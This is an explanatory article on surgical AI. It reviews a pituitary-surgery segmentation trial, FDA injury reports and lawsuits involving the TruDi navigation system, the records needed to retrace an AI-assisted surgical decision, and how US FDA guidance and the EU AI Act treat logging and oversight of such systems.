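Khan and colleagues published their first-in-human study in October 2026. The surgeon Hani Marcus and his team performed all the operations at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery. The researchers had planned to enrol six patients with pituitary tumours but enrolled eight. The system worked in six operations. Before the other two, both on the same day, its computer failed to start because it kept trying to load from a network instead of from its own operating system. The team changed this setting and the fault did not return. In all eight operations the surgeons worked from their usual screen, so they could carry on without the system.

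The computer copied the picture from the main monitor 24 times a second and showed the outlined version on the second monitor 50 to 100 milliseconds later. One foot pedal turned on the outlines and another added the certainty figure. The team used the system just before opening the bone and the membrane in front of the gland, when these surgeons also routinely check image guidance and a Doppler probe. The researchers introduced it as a training tool and did not intend surgeons to base decisions mainly on it.

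### Accuracy for the sella and for the carotid arteries

Before the first operation, the researchers trained the model on video frames from 97 earlier patients and tested it on frames from another 13. Two neurosurgical residents drew the reference outlines and Marcus spot-checked them. The main measure was the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × area of overlap / (area the model outlined + area the experts outlined)

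| Test on 13 patients | Sella | Carotid arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 86.4% | 21.8% |
| Share of the experts' area that the model found | 88.0% | 13.6% |
| Share of the model's area that was correct | 84.7% | 54.3% |

The model missed about 86% of the carotid area in these frames, and almost half of what it labelled as carotid was something else. A surgeon using a model like this can't assume a region is safe just because it has no carotid outline. The sella score is much better, but it doesn't show where the errors are. About 15% of the area labelled as sella was not sella, including some that covered a carotid in the first operation. Mislabelling an artery is much more serious than mislabelling harmless bone.

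Khan and colleagues set no required score in advance. They considered a Dice score of about 70% for the sella a reasonable minimum for a first use, and hoped to improve the carotid outlines during the study.

The scores in the table also come from an earlier version of the model than the surgeons used. After the test, the researchers retrained the model on all 110 patients, including the 13 from the test, and then added each new patient before the next session. The later versions may well have been better, but the researchers report no test scores for them.

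In the operating room, version 2, the first to outline the carotids, found only the centre of the bulge that the artery makes in the bone. With version 2.1, the sella and carotid outlines were both satisfactory in one patient and only partly correct in the next, who had already had two pituitary operations. With version 2.2, only the sella was visible in one patient, and in the other the carotid outline was more accurate and steadier than in the previous session. These observations are consistent with an improving model, but they don't establish it, because the patients changed along with the versions. Results can differ between patients even with the same version, as they did with version 2.1 in two operations on the same day.

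Instruments that passed in front of the anatomy still distorted the outlines, and the carotid outlines still flickered from frame to frame although the software smoothed them.

### What six operations can show

The study shows that a hospital can run such a system during live surgery and can find faults that a test on stored video would miss, such as the start-up failure and a delay that the surgeons noticed in one operation. The delay probably occurred because the computer had been running for two operations in a row.

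It says much less about safety. Reviewers found no events in which the system distracted the surgeon or disrupted the team, and there were no surgical complications. But if the true complication rate were as high as 39%, six operations in a row would still pass without a complication 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ = 0.05

Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the calculation shows how little six good results can rule out, particularly for a rare event such as a carotid injury.

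Blinded reviewers also scored the surgeons' technique from the recordings. The average was 27.2 out of 30 in the six operations with AI and 28.6 in a group of earlier patients. The researchers do not consider this a meaningful decline. The two operations in which the system failed to start scored 26 and 28, which gives no reason to attribute the lower average to the AI, but two operations are too few for a reliable comparison.

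The users, three surgeons and a nurse, gave fairly good ratings, with a median of 78 out of 100 for usability and 4.3 out of 7 for trust. One of the surgeons, Marcus, had checked the training labels and co-wrote the study, so a team without ties to the project might give different ratings.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the outlines improved any decision. The researchers' simulations suggest that AI outlines can help, but in the operating room they focused more on the system's errors than on cases where it might have changed a surgeon's mind for the better. They left for later studies the question of whether surgeons rely too much or too little on the certainty figure, and they did not test what the surgeons understood about the system.

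### Injury reports about a sinus navigation system

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a system that helps ear, nose and throat surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation from February 2026 carried by Tuoi Tre News, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received seven reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury in about three years before the change. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. None of these reports is confirmed.

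According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the reports, the system allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after injuries to a major artery. Both have sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi.

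Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. Integra says the reports show only that a surgeon was using TruDi during an operation in which something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the patients' allegations, partly because a court order keeps relevant records confidential.

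Integra is right about what the reports can show, although it has an interest in the argument. TruDi's AI identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. The displayed position of an instrument also depends on sensors and on how well the system has aligned the scan with the patient's head, both of which a navigation system needs with or without AI. A surgeon could therefore correctly report that TruDi showed an instrument in the wrong place without knowing which part of the system had failed.

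The two strokes are also hard to interpret. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon performed both operations, so the effect of the system can't be separated from that of his technique or his choice of patients.

Beyond TruDi, Reuters found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on its list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true share could be higher, because a clinician who can't retrace an output may not realise that the software was at fault, or lower, if clinicians blamed the software for their own errors. Medtronic, for example, told the FDA that some reports of its monitors missing heart rhythms were due to "user confusion".

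### Reports without a number of operations

The rise from eight reports to at least 100 sounds alarming, and the FDA would have good reason to investigate it. Even per year, the number rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three to about 25. But Reuters gives no number of operations, and the risk to a patient depends on that number. In the following table, only the report counts are real:

| | Operations (invented) | Reports | Reports per 1,000 operations |
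|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4,000 | 8 | 2 |
| With AI, if use grew a lot | 50,000 | 100 | 2 |
| With AI, if use grew less | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

In the second row the risk hasn't changed, and in the third it is five times as high. The public counts fit both.

Incident reports are an unreliable count of events, so counting the operations would not be enough to establish how often incidents occur. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail and that it sometimes receives several about one incident. Other incidents may go unreported. Surgeons may also be more likely to report an incident if they have heard about lawsuits or know that the device uses AI.

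Even a real increase in injuries would be only an association. If surgeons began to use TruDi for more difficult patients after 2021, injuries could rise even if the system had become safer. The invented surgical records show the same distortion. Acclarent may also have changed other parts of the system around the same time.

The patients in Texas are asking a counterfactual question, whether the artery would have been spared without the AI. Suppose a fair comparison showed that AI alone had raised the injury rate from 2 to 10 per 1,000 operations. Two of every ten injuries with AI would then be expected even without it, so the probability that the AI was necessary for a particular injury would be at least 80%. No such comparison exists for TruDi, so a court has to rely mainly on evidence about the individual operation, especially its records.

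### Six records for reconstructing a decision

To reconstruct a decision that a surgeon made with a system like the pituitary one, an investigator would need the following records.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The video frames that the model received | Nobody can rerun the model on the same input |
| Preprocessing, such as cropping, resizing and colour changes | The same video produces different numbers for the network and possibly a different outline |
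| The model version, its settings and the supporting software | The investigator tests a different system from the one the surgeon used |
| The outline and certainty on the screen, with exact times | Nobody can check that the rerun matches what appeared during the operation |
| Which displays the surgeon had switched on | The investigator may blame an outline that the surgeon never saw |
| What the surgeon did before and after the output | Nobody can tell whether the output could have influenced the decision |

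Khan and colleagues recorded the surgical video, the AI overlays and the operating room, had an observer take notes, and tracked model versions. These cover much of the list of records needed to reconstruct a decision. A published study can't show whether the files would allow an exact rerun, which depends on details such as whether the stored video is identical to the frames the model received.

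Ordinary video compression discards some detail, so a borderline pixel might fall on the other side of the outline in a rerun. Uncompressed video at the system's resolution of 1920 × 1080 pixels, with 24 frames a second and three bytes per pixel, takes up about 540 gigabytes an hour. But the surgeon uses the outlines only briefly, and five minutes of video around the pedal presses would need about 45 gigabytes, or less with lossless compression.

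A single frame is not enough, because the pituitary system smooths its certainty figure over time to stop it from jumping about. Khan and colleagues don't give the formula, but suppose that each new display combines 90% of the previous figure with 10% of the model's latest one. If the display shows 92% and the model's certainty suddenly drops to 40%, the next display is

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 40% = 87%

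After six frames, or a quarter of a second, the screen would still show 68%. An investigator who reran only the first uncertain frame would get 40% and might conclude that the surgeon had ignored a clear warning, when the screen had shown 87%. The record therefore has to include both the displayed figure and the preceding frames.

The times matter for a similar reason. A delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds puts the outline on the second monitor one or two frames behind the operation. An instrument or the endoscope may have moved by then, so an outline that was correct for its frame could be slightly wrong for the anatomy when it appears.

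The surgeon's part is the hardest to reconstruct. A room camera can show that the surgeon pressed the pedal and then started drilling, but not necessarily whether they looked at the second monitor. Even eye tracking wouldn't show what they concluded from it. A short spoken comment during the operation, such as "the outline is too wide on the left", would be better evidence than the surgeon's explanation after a complication, when knowing the outcome may affect what they remember.

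With these records, an investigator could examine an outline that overlapped an artery in four steps:

1. Find the pedal press, the frames that preceded it and what the screen showed.
2. Run the saved model version on those frames with the same preprocessing and settings.
3. Compare the new outline and certainty with the saved ones. If they differ by more than a rounding error, look for the missing record before going any further.
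4. If they match, change one thing in the picture, such as the brightness or an instrument, and check whether the outline moves off the artery.

The first three steps retrace the output. The fourth begins to show why the model produced it, though the limits described earlier for unnatural images apply. None of the steps can show what the surgeon would have done with a better outline.

A navigation system needs additional records, including the patient's scan, its alignment with the head and the sensor readings for each instrument. These records could distinguish between the possible faults in a case like those in Texas. If the sensors placed an instrument's tip five millimetres from its true position, the AI's labels might have been correct. If the position was right but the software had labelled an artery as part of the sinus, the AI would be a much more likely cause.

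### Retraining between patients

Retraining makes the third record, the model version, particularly important. In the London study, the researchers expanded the training data after every session, so each session used a different model. In the first operation, the sella outline overlapped a carotid. If the hospital had kept only the latest version, and that version drew the sella correctly, investigators might wrongly blame the recording or the surgeon's account.

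Such a rerun would be misleading even as a test of the newer model. The researchers added the first patient's video to its training data, along with outlines people had drawn. Because the model was in effect trained on the answer for this patient, a correct outline would be weak evidence of how well it would do with the next one.

Keeping the training data and instructions isn't a reliable substitute for keeping the model. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the images, so a second run on the same data can produce a slightly different network. Saving the network takes little storage. The pituitary system is based on a standard vision transformer with roughly 86 million numerical settings, which take up about 350 megabytes at four bytes each. A hospital could store a copy for every patient in far less space than the video takes up.

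Retraining also makes it harder to say how accurate the system was on a given day. If developers use all the patients for training, as Khan and colleagues did, they have none left for a fair test of the new version. They could instead set aside a group of patients permanently and test every version on that group before use. This would leave less data for training, a real loss with only 110 patients, but a surgeon could then find out whether last week's retraining had made the carotid outlines better or worse.

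### United States: an independent review of the basis

US law contains a test that sounds like a right to retrace a decision, but it has a different purpose. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act determines which software for clinicians is not a medical device and therefore escapes FDA regulation as one. Congress added it through the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016. Software must meet all four criteria:

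1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it for a decision about an individual patient.

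The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not legally binding, and developers may use other approaches that satisfy the law.

A system that outlines anatomy on surgical video would fail the first criterion because it analyses medical images, so it would count as a device however well it explained itself. The FDA gives the similar example of software that reconstructs the airways from a CT scan to help a surgeon place markers in the lung. The guidance doesn't cover the other requirements that apply to such systems as devices, so it includes no instruction for hospitals to keep the surgical video or for developers to save each version of a model.

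Software that supports urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion. The FDA reasons that a clinician doing a critical, time-sensitive task is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that people over-rely on automation more when they must act quickly. According to the National Law Review, the agency previously treated urgency mainly as a reason to fail the third criterion, and the 2026 text removed most of that language. The new approach makes more sense, because a recommendation is still a recommendation when the clinician has too little time to check it.

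In its examples, the FDA treats software for planning an operation differently from software used while performing it. One program estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, using the patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this program if it meets the other conditions and a clinician reviews the result. A program that predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements, and is meant to prompt immediate action, remains a device.

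For software that could meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- The intended use, users and patients.
- The input data that the software needs, and how to obtain them.
- A plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of its validation.
- Relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

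In one of its examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer describes the program's purpose, its users and a training set of 100,000 cases, but the program still fails because the clinician can't find out which information from the patient's record it used, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the suggestions.

These requirements are sensible for a first check, but software can meet them without being retraceable. A developer could describe the method, list the inputs and name the main variables, then overwrite the model with a new version the following week. The guidance also doesn't require developers to test whether a stated reason matches the computation. It mentions that some developers may need to test usability, and the prediction tasks described earlier would be a good way to do that.

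The FDA oversees AI systems classified as devices but doesn't necessarily require a clinical trial. Reuters reports that most AI devices don't have to be tested on patients before they reach the market, because manufacturers can cite devices that the FDA has already authorised, even ones without AI. A physician who acts on a wrong outline may therefore have no reviewable basis for it and no trial results from patients.

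### European Union: logs, oversight and a limited right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring records, but its main duties for surgical AI do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from:

- 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit checks and the pricing of health insurance.
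- 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices among the Annex I products, so 2028 is the relevant date for most surgical systems that count as high-risk. The dates are fixed even if the technical standards meant to help developers comply are late. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by then.

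Four of the postponed duties relate to retracing a decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the systems' use. The Act sets minimum log contents, including some input data, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It doesn't list the input video or the model version as required contents for surgical systems. A surgical log could therefore record that the system was on at 10:42 and displayed "Sella: 92%" without containing enough to reproduce the outline.

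Under Article 13, the developer must give the hospital instructions that help it interpret the output and, where relevant, explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The developer must also declare any changes to the system that it had planned at the time of the initial safety assessment. A developer that intends to retrain a model regularly would therefore have to consider the retraining before the first sale.

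Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of the risk of over-reliance, ignore or override the output, and stop the system. The pedals in the London study are a simple control of this kind, because the outlines stay off unless the surgeon wants them. Providing controls is easier than ensuring that people understand the system. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often failed to help clinicians reject wrong advice, so a hospital can't assume that adding explanations to an interface makes oversight effective.

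**Storage (Articles 18 and 19).** Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. They must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be far too short for a surgical dispute. The two TruDi patients had surgery in June 2022 and May 2023, and their lawsuits were still in progress in February 2026. Rules on medical records may require hospitals to keep some of the same data for longer, but won't necessarily cover a developer's model files.

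These duties may also shrink before they take effect. The amended Act allows the European Commission to limit several of them, including those on logs and oversight, where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify the details by 2 August 2027, and medical devices could be among the products affected. Systems that reach the market before August 2028 will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. It is unclear whether routine retraining would count.

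Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the organisation that used the AI for a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. In surgery, this right belongs to the patient, not the surgeon. It covers only decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, which includes some medical uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, but not outlining anatomy during an operation. A patient with a carotid injury would therefore probably have to seek the records through medical or liability law.

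The start date of this right is also less clear than the others. Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a hospital could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.
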